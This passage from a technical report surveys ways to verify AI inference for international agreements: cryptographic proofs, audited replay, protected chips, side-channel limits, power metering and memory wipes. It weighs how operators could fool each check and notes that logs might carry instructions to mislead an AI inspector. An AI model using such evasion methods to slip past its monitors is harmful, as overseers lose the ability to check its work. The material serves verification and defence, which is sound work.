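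Anchuri and colleagues found that a simpler test, checking numbers at random places in the model, doesn't work well because a substitute model's inconsistencies usually appear only in the late layers. A check in an early layer would probably pass. A path always crosses the late layers and ends at an input that the operator can't change.

Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, substitute models with clearly different behaviour never passed, and neither did several kinds of forged record. But an operator could instead alter the real model's answer in subtler ways, which checking a random path would be very unlikely to catch. Anchuri and colleagues leave this as an open problem for language models.

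The method also reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values to the auditor. Long contexts increase the amount of data it must handle. Checking one attention value at the end of the example log could require opening a million keys of 128 numbers each, or about 130 MB, and the operator would have to commit to at least 4 TB of intermediate values for that log.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers disagree about an answer, a referee repeatedly narrows down where their computations diverge until it finds a single step, then checks only that step. The referee doesn't have to run the model, but both servers have already run it in full.

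### Having the operator run the check

In Guo and colleagues' system, IMMACULATE, the auditor poses as a customer and never runs the model. The operator first publishes a hash of a full-precision version of its model. During normal service, it saves up to about 1 KB of data per token about the model's scores and sends a hash of this data with each answer.

When the auditor reveals itself, the operator must run the full-precision model on the same request. This second run must use the same tokens and experts as the first, so that one small difference can't make the two runs diverge. The operator then proves how far apart the two sets of scores were. The scores needn't match exactly, so the operator can keep its ordinary software.

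Guo and colleagues tested models as large as Llama 3 70B, measuring the distance between two sets of token probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. When that model was run honestly with 16-bit arithmetic, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of its choices. The share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and to 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model answered instead.

Saving the data slowed the operator's service by 0.3% to 1.0%. The prototype runs the full-precision model in protected hardware on a CPU rather than producing a cryptographic proof. Each run takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference on GPUs. If a service handled a billion requests a day, 3,000 such runs a day would add at most 0.3% to its total running time, and they would use cheaper chips.

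Guo and colleagues exclude a provider that uses extra compute to serve an alternative model. That is reasonable for a commercial service, but a state hiding forbidden work might be willing to use the extra compute.

### Proving an answer without revealing the model

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the operator can show, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced an answer. Software turns the run into a huge set of equations between whole numbers, and the operator proves it knows values that satisfy them all.

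Such a proof can be much quicker to check than the original computation was to run, because random tests can detect false equations with little computation. Suppose the operator claims that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, gives C. Repeating the full calculation takes a billion multiplications, but the auditor can instead choose a random list x of 1,000 numbers and check that A(Bx) = Cx, which takes three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, along with lookup tables for functions such as exponentials.

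The operator does most of the computation, because producing a proof requires cryptographic operations for every step of the model's arithmetic. Cankaya reports that the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Ong and colleagues instead give 803 seconds as the time to validate a proof, and estimate 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Their estimate counts a separate proof for each token, but a single pass can cover all of them.

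Proving was even slower before zkLLM. *NanoZK* (2026) lists proving times for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, of 67 minutes with an earlier system and 15.8 seconds with zkLLM. Its own method proves each layer separately, so several machines can share the work and an auditor can re-check chosen layers.

Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another system and compares it with FlashProve and zkLLM. The table uses those figures and Cankaya's. Its last row divides the proving time by the number of active parameters and tokens, though each system used a different type of GPU.

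| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 401 billion, 16 billion active | 32 billion parameters |
| Tokens in one pass | 2,048 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Proving time on one GPU | 803 s | 9 s per pass, in batches of 24 | 92.5 s |
| Time per billion active parameters and 1,000 tokens | 30 s | 0.56 s | 0.7 s |

According to *FlashProve-Next*, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as ordinary prefill. Pogorelec (2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens in its own serving software. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

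The auditor's share of the work is small. A FlashProve proof is about 18.8 MB. Sable's proofs are 106 to 477 MiB, and one CPU core checks them in 19 to 56 seconds. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. At 3,000 proofs a day, the leak would take about a week.

### Does sampling make slow proofs affordable?

Cankaya argues that slow proofs can already be useful because the auditor needs few of them. One GPU produces about 108 proofs a day, at 803 seconds each. In his table, he assumes a fleet of 200,000 GPUs serving 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model.

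| GPUs making proofs | Share of fleet | Proofs per day | False share ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | about 110 | above 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 1,100 | above 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 11,000 | above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | about 108,000 | above 0.0028% |

The third row applies the sampling rule from the previous section, which gives 3 divided by about 11,000, or roughly 0.028%. With 100 GPUs, the operator proves one request in 1.6 million.

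One objection is that to prove a late token, the operator must also prove everything that came before it. The 10,000th token in a context depends on the keys and values of the 9,999 before it, and if the proof didn't cover those, the operator could supply them from another model. Suppose that proving takes 80 times as much computing as inference, and that the auditor asks for proof of one token in a million. Proving the sampled tokens alone would add 0.008% to the operator's computing. If every sampled token were the 10,000th in its context, proving the earlier tokens as well would bring that to 80%.

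Cankaya's table avoids this problem because it counts whole requests. Each proof covers the full sequence of 2,048 tokens in one pass, so the table's figures already include the context and every output token. The problem is therefore a reason to sample whole requests instead of single tokens. It still applies to FlashProve's default setting, which proves only one token per pass. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard.

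Caching brings the problem back for agents. For the last request in the 20-request session described earlier, the operator computed only about 2,000 new tokens, but a proof of that request would have to cover a context about 120 times that length. Proving the whole session in one pass avoids most of this waste, just as re-running it in one pass does.

### Larger models and longer logs

Cankaya also extends his table to a model 100 times larger. He infers from zkLLM's results that proving time grows with roughly the square root of model size, so each proof would take 10 times as long, or 8,030 GPU-seconds. Ruling out a false share above 0.028% would then take 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet.

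That is a large extrapolation from models of at most 13 billion parameters. If proving time grew in direct proportion to model size, the same assurance would take 10,000 GPUs, or 5% of the fleet.

The newer systems make this less of a concern. Even with proportional growth, a pass of 2,048 tokens through the larger model would take about 1,500 GPU-seconds at FlashProve's rate and 1,900 at Sable's. Both are well below Cankaya's estimate of 8,030, which now looks cautious for short requests. But neither system has proved inference for a model with more than about 32 billion active parameters, and mixtures of experts can take more proving time per active parameter. Sable took 122 seconds for a model with 32 billion active parameters and 85 seconds for one with 3 billion active out of 30 billion.

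Log length matters more. The next table applies FlashProve's overhead, a factor of 71 to 93, to the example model's one-pass check. A proof is equally convincing no matter who owns the machine that produced it, so the audit needs one set of proving hardware instead of three clusters.

| Length of log | One-pass check | Proof | Share of a 200,000-GPU fleet for 3,000 proofs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
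| 10,000 tokens | 0.07 s | 5–7 s | under 0.01% |
| 88,000 tokens | 0.8 s | about 1 min | 0.07–0.09% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 34 s | 40–53 min | 3–4% |

The middle row is for logs as long as the median request in the coding-agent benchmark. At that length, proofs take far less than the 1% of hardware cost that Cankaya considers ideal. For million-token logs, they take more than 1%, and at least seven times as much hardware as exact replay on three clusters.

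The figure in the last row is probably too low, because it applies the same overhead to logs about 1,000 times longer than FlashProve's test passes. Sable's timings suggest that attention is especially slow to prove. Sable took 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096 tokens but 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384, the same total. In a simple fit to these timings, attention accounts for about half of the 398 seconds. Attention time grows with the square of the sequence length, so a single sequence of a million tokens would take Sable's single GPU about eight and a half days.

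By the same fit, an attention operation takes about seven times as long to prove as one that uses the weights. If FlashProve behaves similarly, proving one example log would take four to five hours of rack time, and proving 3,000 a day would take about a fifth of the fleet. This estimate is very rough because it combines two different systems and extrapolates a long way, but it would put routine proofs of million-token logs well above the 10% that Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept.

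### Proving the model that actually ran

These systems all prove computations on a whole-number version of the model, while operators normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic. The two versions don't always choose the same token. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version picks a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. At that rate, a 444-token answer from an honest operator would contain about 30 to 40 mismatches.

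The operator could avoid them by serving the whole-number version to its customers. Sable is designed for this. Unlike FlashProve, it also proves that the operator followed the sampling and stopping rules. But Sable's version predicts text slightly worse than the original, with 8.3% higher perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Cankaya's emulator reproduces the GPU's rounding outside a proof. He suggests doing the same inside one, but calls this an open problem.

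Mistakes in a proof system can also make it accept false answers. Sable, for example, does its arithmetic with numbers that wrap around at about two billion, like the hours on a clock. If a sum exceeded that limit unnoticed, a wrong result might satisfy the equations. Solberg therefore proves bounds for every step. The proof-checking program Lean verified FlashProve's protocol, but the code that implements it was only tested.

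*FlashProve-Next* instead proves random parts of the original floating-point run. The operator records the values between steps and proves a sample of the steps, allowing each a set amount of rounding error. Steps that take more compute are more likely to be in the sample.

At the default of 315 samples per answer, an operator could skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. A proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. On the largest model tested, with 30 billion parameters, the prototype proved only one type of check, and the weights it used were public.

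An operator can take some shortcuts without exceeding the rounding allowance, such as ignoring earlier tokens that receive very little attention. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model with contexts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, this could cut computing by 34% to 55% if the check covered only the outputs, and by 19% to 37% if it also covered one extra number from the attention calculation. The savings grew with the length of the context, so they would probably be larger still on the example log.

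## Whose hardware can do the re-run without exposing secrets?

A re-run needs the operator's weights, its inference code and its users' text. The operator won't send these to a machine the auditor controls, and the auditor has little reason to trust results from a machine the operator controls. Engineers have proposed several solutions, but nobody has yet built one that would satisfy two hostile states.

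Operators guard their weights closely. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of a Google model in which the organisers wanted to keep both the weights and the test questions secret. The organisers knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that the evaluator could keep its questions secret.

Cankaya advises against the obvious solution, which is to make a chip that both sides have inspected. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the trace impurities in its silicon, which are nearly impossible to check even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

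### The auditor's machine on the operator's site

In *trusted replay*, the auditor re-runs the inference on a machine it trusts, which the operator keeps in a sealed room. The auditor knows exactly which weights and code produced the result. But the operator's secrets are on somebody else's hardware, so the operator has to control everything that leaves the room.

In Cankaya's proposed design, the auditor's challenges enter through a one-way optical link that has only a laser at the sending end and only a receiver at the other. The verdict leaves through the operator's equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on in batches or at random times. This removes anything the auditor's machine might have hidden in the shape or timing of the pulses. A passive splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the auditor's machine, so it can detect whether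 the operator changed the verdict.

The machine can't leave the site with the operator's weights still in its storage. One way to wipe it is to fill it with random data and then request random samples of it. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the fast memory of a group of racks, but hours for their solid-state drives. A cautious operator might insist on destroying the drives.

### The operator's machine under the auditor's control

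One option in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* is *untrusted replay*, in which the operator supplies the machine and the auditor seals it in an enclosure. The operator's data stay on its own hardware, but the operator still has to make sure the enclosure contains no sensors that could pick up the machine's emissions.

The auditor worries that the machine might return the logged outputs without running the model. The enclosure stops the operator from sending in those outputs during the check, but the operator could have stored them in the machine beforehand, since a day's output tokens at OpenRouter's volume take up only 0.8 TB. The auditor should therefore seal the machine before the operator generates the logs, and afterwards let in only the inputs it has chosen to check.

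Even then, the auditor can't tell which program the machine is running. A match shows that some program can produce the logged output from the logged input without further data. This helps limit hidden information in the output, but it doesn't prove that an approved model ran.

### Withholding the expected answer

A doctored machine can fake a match only if it knows what to match. Cankaya therefore pairs a small, simple device that the auditor trusts, called the instructor, with a fast machine that nobody has to trust, called the executor. A check has four steps:

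1. The instructor checks the challenged log against its hash.
2. It gives the executor the input and the declared model, but not the recorded result.
3. The executor runs the model and returns its own result.
4. The instructor compares the two results.

Suppose a forbidden model wrote "Lyon" in a log where the declared model would have written "Paris". To hide this, a doctored executor would have to return "Lyon", but it has no information about which word the log contains.

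The instructor's workload is small. If the executor returns the 128 highest scores for each output token, 3,000 example logs a day produce 300 GB of data, or about 3.5 MB per second. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype that also uses a small device to check a larger processor. The code describing its circuits is only 3,543 lines long, short enough to verify mathematically.

However, an ordinary one-pass check gives the executor the logged output as part of its input, so a doctored executor could look up each next token and give it a high score. The instructor can prevent this by releasing each token only after the executor has returned its prediction for that position. This token-by-token replay takes at least 117 seconds of rack time per example log, instead of 34.

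In Cankaya's example, the executor receives the tokens but not a record of the model's internal values. However, matching internal values don't show that the model wrote the answer. The instructor could also mix in decoys, which are copies of logs with a few tokens changed, to catch an executor that favours whatever token it sees. Such an executor would approve the changed tokens too.

The operator might also encode the answer in the logged input so that a doctored executor could recognise it. Withholding the answer is therefore safest when the operator didn't supply the executor.

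### Chips with protected execution

Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected parts of processors, could let the operator and the auditor use the same machine. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how they work. The processor encrypts the data it puts in memory. It also hashes the software it loads at startup and signs the hash with a key linked to a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The operator and the auditor can each check this signed report, called an *attestation*, before releasing the keys to their data.

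The August 2026 Google test used this method. AVERI, an institute that develops AI audits, ran unpublished safety prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in Google's cloud. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the set-up hid the prompts from Google and the weights from AVERI. AVERI didn't re-run any logs, but an auditor could load a log in the same way.

Both sides also had code they didn't want to reveal. MINT Research explains that the design lets each side redact parts of its code, provided those parts call only approved functions that can't reach the network. An auditor can then approve code without reading all of it. In the test, Google's model used some proprietary code that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict in this way. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google.

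The organisers put the slowdown at under 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements rather than the test itself. They found that legal agreements and code review made up most of the cost. However, the test model ran on a single H100 GPU, while the example model needs half a rack, and encrypted clusters of several machines are the project's next goal.

Protected execution is far slower on ordinary processors than on a GPU. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's servers.

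| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, protected | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| CPU, unprotected, same number of cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, unprotected, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

The protection reduced speed by only 10%, but it required a larger rented machine, which more than doubled the cost. Most of the gap with the GPU came from using a CPU at all.

The protection has been broken many times. Gloria Z describes attacks in which someone with physical access taps the connection between the processor and its memory to extract keys. She considers these fairly easy for a state that owns the machine. Spectre and Foreshadow used software to read protected memory by exploiting how processors run instructions before confirming they are needed. PlunderVolt changed the processor's voltage to cause errors that exposed keys. Manufacturers can patch some of these flaws,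 but the timing and volume of a machine's activity can still reveal information about its data.

The manufacturer's keys are a harder problem, because anyone who has them could sign a false attestation without using the chip. If the United States and China audited each other with American chips, China would have to trust that no American agency had obtained the keys. Protected execution therefore suits audits of companies better than audits between rival states.

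### Three clusters that check each other

The MIRI plan uses three small clusters so that it doesn't rely on any one machine. One is trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each sits in its own sealed enclosure in the operator's data centre. Splitters send every cluster the same data, and nothing leaves unless the clusters' results agree. Each party can use its own instructor and executor.

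The operator can use its own cluster to check that the auditor's cluster has output only the correct verdict. The auditor's cluster prevents the operator from passing a false log. The clusters need different suppliers, hardware and software, because an attacker could use a shared flaw to compromise them all.

Arms-control engineers have built simpler systems on a similar principle. CIVET, for example, analyses radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes.

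Cankaya thinks the environment could be as small as three server racks. With one example rack per cluster, it could run about 2,500 one-pass checks of the example log a day. If all of them are clean, the auditor can rule out a false share above 0.12% with 95% confidence.

Extra clusters make a false verdict less likely, but they also add machines that could leak the operator's data. Schnabl and colleagues point out the same trade-off for protected chips. If an audit runs on several makers' chips, each party can choose which result to trust, but a single compromised chip is enough to expose the data.

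| Arrangement | What the parties have to trust | Racks for 3,000 one-pass checks a day | Main way secrets could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's machine on the operator's site | The operator trusts the sealed room | 1.2 | Signals from the auditor's machine |
| Operator's machine in the auditor's enclosure | The auditor trusts that the machine can't fake a match | 1.2, or 4.1 for exact replay with the answers withheld | Sensors in the enclosure |
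| Protected chips | Both trust the manufacturer | 1.2, plus about 5% | Broken protection or stolen data keys |
| Three clusters | Each party trusts its own cluster | 3.5 | Signals from another party's cluster |

The location of the audit environments is still undecided. If every data centre has one, no confidential data has to leave the site, but there are more rooms to guard. A shared environment is easier to guard, but the operator would have to send it encrypted weights and logs. Cankaya also leaves open how to supply power to the clusters without creating another route for leaks.

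### What can leak at one kilobit per second

Signals can escape even from a sealed machine. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) cites an experiment that used ordinary memory chips as a radio transmitter to send 100,000 bits per second through 15 cm of concrete. Another experiment used purpose-built equipment to send 17 million bits per second as sound through about 6 cm of steel.

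Metal enclosures, electrical filters, jammers, sensors and inspections can reduce such leaks. MIRI expects them to limit hidden traffic to a few kilobits per second, with parts that cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster. This estimate comes from a three-week literature review, not a test. MIRI was also considering how to stop an operator from smuggling results out of its own data centre, whereas here the operator fears a leak from the auditor's machine.

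At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10⁹ seconds

Shorter secrets would leave much sooner.

| Secret | Approximate size | Time at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the example model | 10 TB | 2,500 years |
| Weights of a smaller model | 1 TB | 250 years |
| All tokens of the example log | 3 MB | 7 hours |
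| Ten-page description of a new model design | 30 KB | 4 minutes |
| Typical answer of 444 tokens | 1.3 KB | 11 seconds |
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.3 seconds |

The inference code may reveal design ideas that took a company years of research, and a ten-page summary could be enough for a competitor to copy them. Users' text is also easy to leak. A channel of one kilobit per second can carry the full text of about three example logs in a day, and a malicious machine could select the most sensitive ones.

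Cankaya therefore accepts practically no leakage to the auditor and warns that even a few bits could matter. To keep a one-page secret of 3 KB from leaking within ten years, the operator would have to limit leaks to about one bit every four hours. This is more practical in a small environment. The operator can also search the surrounding area for receivers, since a hidden signal is useless unless somebody records it.

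A machine can leak information by failing. If the auditor's cluster deliberately returns a wrong result, the clusters disagree and the check produces no verdict, which gives the auditor one bit of information. If the auditor can see which of 3,000 checks failed, the failure can carry almost 12 bits. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a limit for such failures and investigate any machine that exceeds it.

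### What engineers have built so far

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, tracks the field in its Verification SITREP. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the SITREP finds significant progress on algorithms for checking work by recomputation. But the SITREP grades the security of recomputation servers "not on track", along with physical security and the installation of network taps. Experts have not started red-teaming recomputation, which means trying to break the system.

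Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot recomputation system. The system combines network taps with DiFR, the tolerance check described earlier, on one rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so holding the example model's weights alone would take 71 of them.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is setting up a test site at a government-funded research institute with two servers of eight H100 GPUs each. An independent red team will choose its own attacks, and the project will publish the results even if the system fails. The first version will check where the chips are, whether their power use and network traffic fit the declared jobs, and which model is loaded, but it won't re-run logs. Lucid also plans prototypes for recomputation and wants key parts of the technology red-teamed within 18 months. It says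 the first system won't be good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

### Getting chips that match the operator's

For a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, three audit clusters need 4 to 12 racks, so getting enough chips is unlikely to be a problem if they are sold on the open market. But some operators design their own chips, as Google does with its TPUs, and the auditor may not be able to get them from anyone else. Export controls may also prevent a rival state from buying the operator's chips.

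The auditor could ask to use some of the operator's racks and pick them at random, so that the operator couldn't doctor a few in advance. But random selection doesn't help against a hidden function in the chip's design, because every chip would have it. In that case, the auditor would have to treat the racks as untrusted and withhold the expected answers from them.

Cankaya treats a chip as trusted only if the party relying on it made it domestically. A country that can't make frontier chips could therefore build only the small instructor itself and would have to use foreign chips as executors.

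An auditor without the operator's type of chip could emulate it, but emulation is too slow for routine checks of million-token logs. It is faster to re-run the logs on different chips and check that the results match within a tolerance, but someone has to adapt the operator's code to those chips. If the three clusters use different chips from one another, their pass-or-fail results may also differ for logs close to the pass mark.

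If an operator receives a new type of chip first, the auditor can wait for its own chips to arrive, because the hashes prevent the operator from changing the logs. But cheating could go undetected until then. An agreement could prevent this delay by reserving a few racks of each new type for audits before the operator puts the rest into service.

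## What can an audit miss when every re-run matches?

Suppose two rival states have built an audit environment that both accept, and all 3,000 of a day's re-runs match. The auditor has good evidence that the declared programs produced the logged outputs, although the sample may have missed a rare false log and the outputs may carry some hidden information. The matches don't show that the agreement allowed those programs, or that the chips ran nothing else.

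### Was the program allowed?

Checking a model against an approved list is easier than judging what someone used it for. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch. The computation is ordinary, so only the text can reveal the violation.

He suggests having AI inspectors read the text inside the audit environment. In Agentic Witnessing, a protocol he cites, the inspecting model may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits what it can leak. But an inspector may wrongly flag harmless logs, so an audit can lead to false accusations even when every re-run matches. Logged text may also contain instructions meant to mislead the inspector.

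A match doesn't show that a job was inference rather than training. A training step takes some text and the current weights and returns slightly different weights, and a re-run can reproduce those as faithfully as an answer. An auditor with its own machine could read the code, but code can be long and deliberately obscure, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program does. The parties could approve every program in advance, but an operator that installs a new build every week would need weekly approval.

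### Limits too small for a training run

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require the operator to reveal confidential information. A data centre's work is *compartmentalized* if it divides into units that each have a small input, a small output and limited computation. Every unit starts from the same frozen model and code. Inference fits this description because each answer depends only on the model and the text of its own session.

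A million-token log takes up 3 to 4 MB. Training on a trillion tokens, far fewer than frontier models use, would need a million times as much input. Training also takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as prefill, because it also involves calculating how to change each weight. For the example model, training on a trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 600,000 times as many as a one-pass check of the example log.

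The operator can't divide the training run into small steps and declare each as a unit, because each step needs the results of the one before, and those are too large to enter a unit as input or leave as output. They include the updated weights and the *optimizer state*, the extra numbers that training software keeps for each weight to decide how to adjust it. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the weights take 5.6 TB at 16 bits, and one or two more numbers per weight bring the total to between 11 and 17 TB, which is three to six million times the size of the log.

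Sending the training state out in pieces would be very slow. Even if every output token carried training data, a service with OpenRouter's volume could send out at most 400 GB a day. At that rate, one copy of the state would take four to six weeks to send, and a frontier run updates its weights many thousands of times.

A training run could exchange less than its full state, so the limits have to be tight enough to stop training even with the least data-intensive method anyone finds. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre couldn't pass their checks during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to defeat them. The parties would also need an exception to the limits for loading new models, since the example model's next version would have 10 TB of weights.

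Slow network links could impose a similar limit physically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes small groups of chips whose outside connections are too slow for training. Chips that train a model together exchange *gradients*, which specify how to change each weight. At an illustrative limit of 10 MB per second, the example log's tokens would cross the link in under half a second, while one 8-bit gradient for the example model would take almost 12 days. Inspectors could check the cables and networking equipment without seeing any code. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* is meant to test the idea on AI accelerators, because the proposed limits so far come from theoretical calculations.

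Neither limit restricts how the answers are used afterwards. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large part of reinforcement learning is inference, so a perfectly accurate inference log may record the production of training data for use elsewhere.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

An operator could run all its declared work honestly and use the remaining chip time for undeclared work. With *resource accounting*, the auditor works out how much chip time the declared work needs and compares it with how much the operator has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets the goal of accounting for enough of the available chip-hours that the rest are too few for a large training run.

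Accounting also makes the logs harder to forge. Baker and colleagues note that it may let the auditor assume the operator had no more computing power to fake a job than the job itself would have needed.

The calculation depends on how efficiently the operator's chips worked. Suppose the operator declares 225 example logs for one rack in one day. At full memory bandwidth, the rack needs 117 seconds per log, so the declared work takes 7.3 hours and leaves 16.7 hours unexplained. At a quarter of that bandwidth, each log takes 384 seconds, and the 225 logs fill the day. An auditor who has only the logs could therefore put the unexplained share of the day anywhere from zero to 70%.

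Exact re-runs can narrow this range. As Cankaya explains, they can confirm the batch size, the kernels and how the operator split the model across chips. The auditor can then simulate the operator's hardware, or time the replay on the same type of chip, to find out how long the work should have taken. A tolerance check is less useful for this because it may not reveal a false batch size.

Even an accurate estimate will usually leave much of the chips' capacity unaccounted for, because honest operators get far fewer requests at night. Busy chips have unused capacity too, since they spend most of decode waiting for memory. A second job could use some of that spare capacity for arithmetic, although it would compete with the first job for memory.

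A small remainder can matter in a large fleet. One percent of 200,000 GPUs is 2,000 GPUs, which would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days at 40% of their 8-bit peak. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a US executive order temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### What a power meter can rule out

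Every operation uses energy, so an independent power meter gives the auditor some evidence about computation that the re-runs don't cover. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation such a meter could miss, as a share of the operations the chip could perform in the same period in the declared number format.

The energy per operation varies too much for a precise answer. On NVIDIA's A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because of the number format. Even when the auditor knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the figure can be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19, depending mainly on the values the chip multiplies. The auditor has to accept a total that is consistent with the upper figure. If the declared work actually used less, the difference could have powered something else:

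hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. More declared work creates more uncertainty about energy but leaves less time. The two limits meet when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity:

energy limit: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

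time limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

In the first line, 0.51 is the lowest measured energy for an extra operation, in picojoules, and 0.26 is the allowance for idle energy. The factor of 2 in the second line allows for hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic, which an A100 can do twice as fast as 16-bit, so the meter could miss more operations than the chip could perform in the declared format.

This is an upper limit that real schedules may never reach, and it falls as the auditor learns or assumes more. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy an honest run could have used.

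| What the auditor knows or assumes, in addition to the row above | Most hidden work the meter could miss |
|---|---|
| Power readings and the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| Energy use of the declared work, measured in a re-run at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the tested transformer layers | 0.071 |
| The chip is never cold and idle during the period | 0.059 |

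Re-runs and power readings therefore support each other. The power calculation assumes that the declared work really ran, and a re-run can confirm this. A re-run also measures how much energy that work should have taken. But the energy per operation depends on the chip's clock speed, which auditors have no deployable way to observe. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1 even with re-runs.

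The two lowest figures depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip. All the measurements come from A100s, and the 0.34 figure depends on the assumption that the auditor's chips use almost the same energy as the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole facility, where the operator can choose how to spread the declared work over many chips.

Changes in power use over time may still help show whether the work was training or inference. Training repeats similar steps at a fairly steady rate. The batch in inference keeps changing, so inference has no characteristic frequency in the simulated power traces of *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

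*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a related method on one H200. The method records the current the GPU draws during permitted work as a reference, then flags any five-second window that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, including training disguised in several ways. The monitor raises an alarm only after several flagged windows, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, a fleet of 200,000 would produce more than half a million false alarms a day. The tested model had only 168 million parameters. Kimpson also warns that a corrupted reference recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of a fault.

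### Wiping the memory

A hidden training run also has to keep its weights and optimizer state somewhere between steps. If the auditor can make the operator periodically erase every chip and disk and then reload only approved models and software, the run loses its progress unless the operator has saved it elsewhere.

The operator can prove that it has erased the memory by filling it with random data and answering requests for samples, as described earlier for the auditor's machine. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a version called a *proof of secure erasure*, in which the machine calculates the data from a short random seed sent by the auditor and has about a millisecond for each reply. In Amodo's CPU set-up, recalculating a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor can calculate only about 41,000 in that time, so it can answer reliably only if it has stored the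 data, which leaves no room for anything else.

All the connected machines have to be full at the same time, or the operator could move data between them during the test. Some memory must also hold the wiping software. Amodo Design expects this to take less than 1 GiB, which is tiny compared with the state of a large training run. Network switches contain memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

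Amodo Design estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray, a unit of the previous generation's rack, would take 43 minutes without disks and about 24 hours with 15 TB of disk storage. Amodo scaled up both figures from tests on smaller hardware. Its 1 TB test drive was advertised at 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160 MB per second over a complete write.

| Frequency of wipes | Chip time lost without disks | Chip time lost with disks |
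|---|---|---|
| Daily | 3% | All of it |
| Weekly | 0.4% | 14% |
| Monthly | 0.1% | 3% |

Only weekly or monthly wipes that exclude disks would stay below the 1% overhead that Cankaya considers ideal. Amodo Design plans to test writing to several disks in parallel and is considering data centres that keep storage outside the compute trays. A wipe also can't show what a machine did beforehand, so an operator could still run hidden jobs that finish between two wipes.

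### Chips outside the agreement

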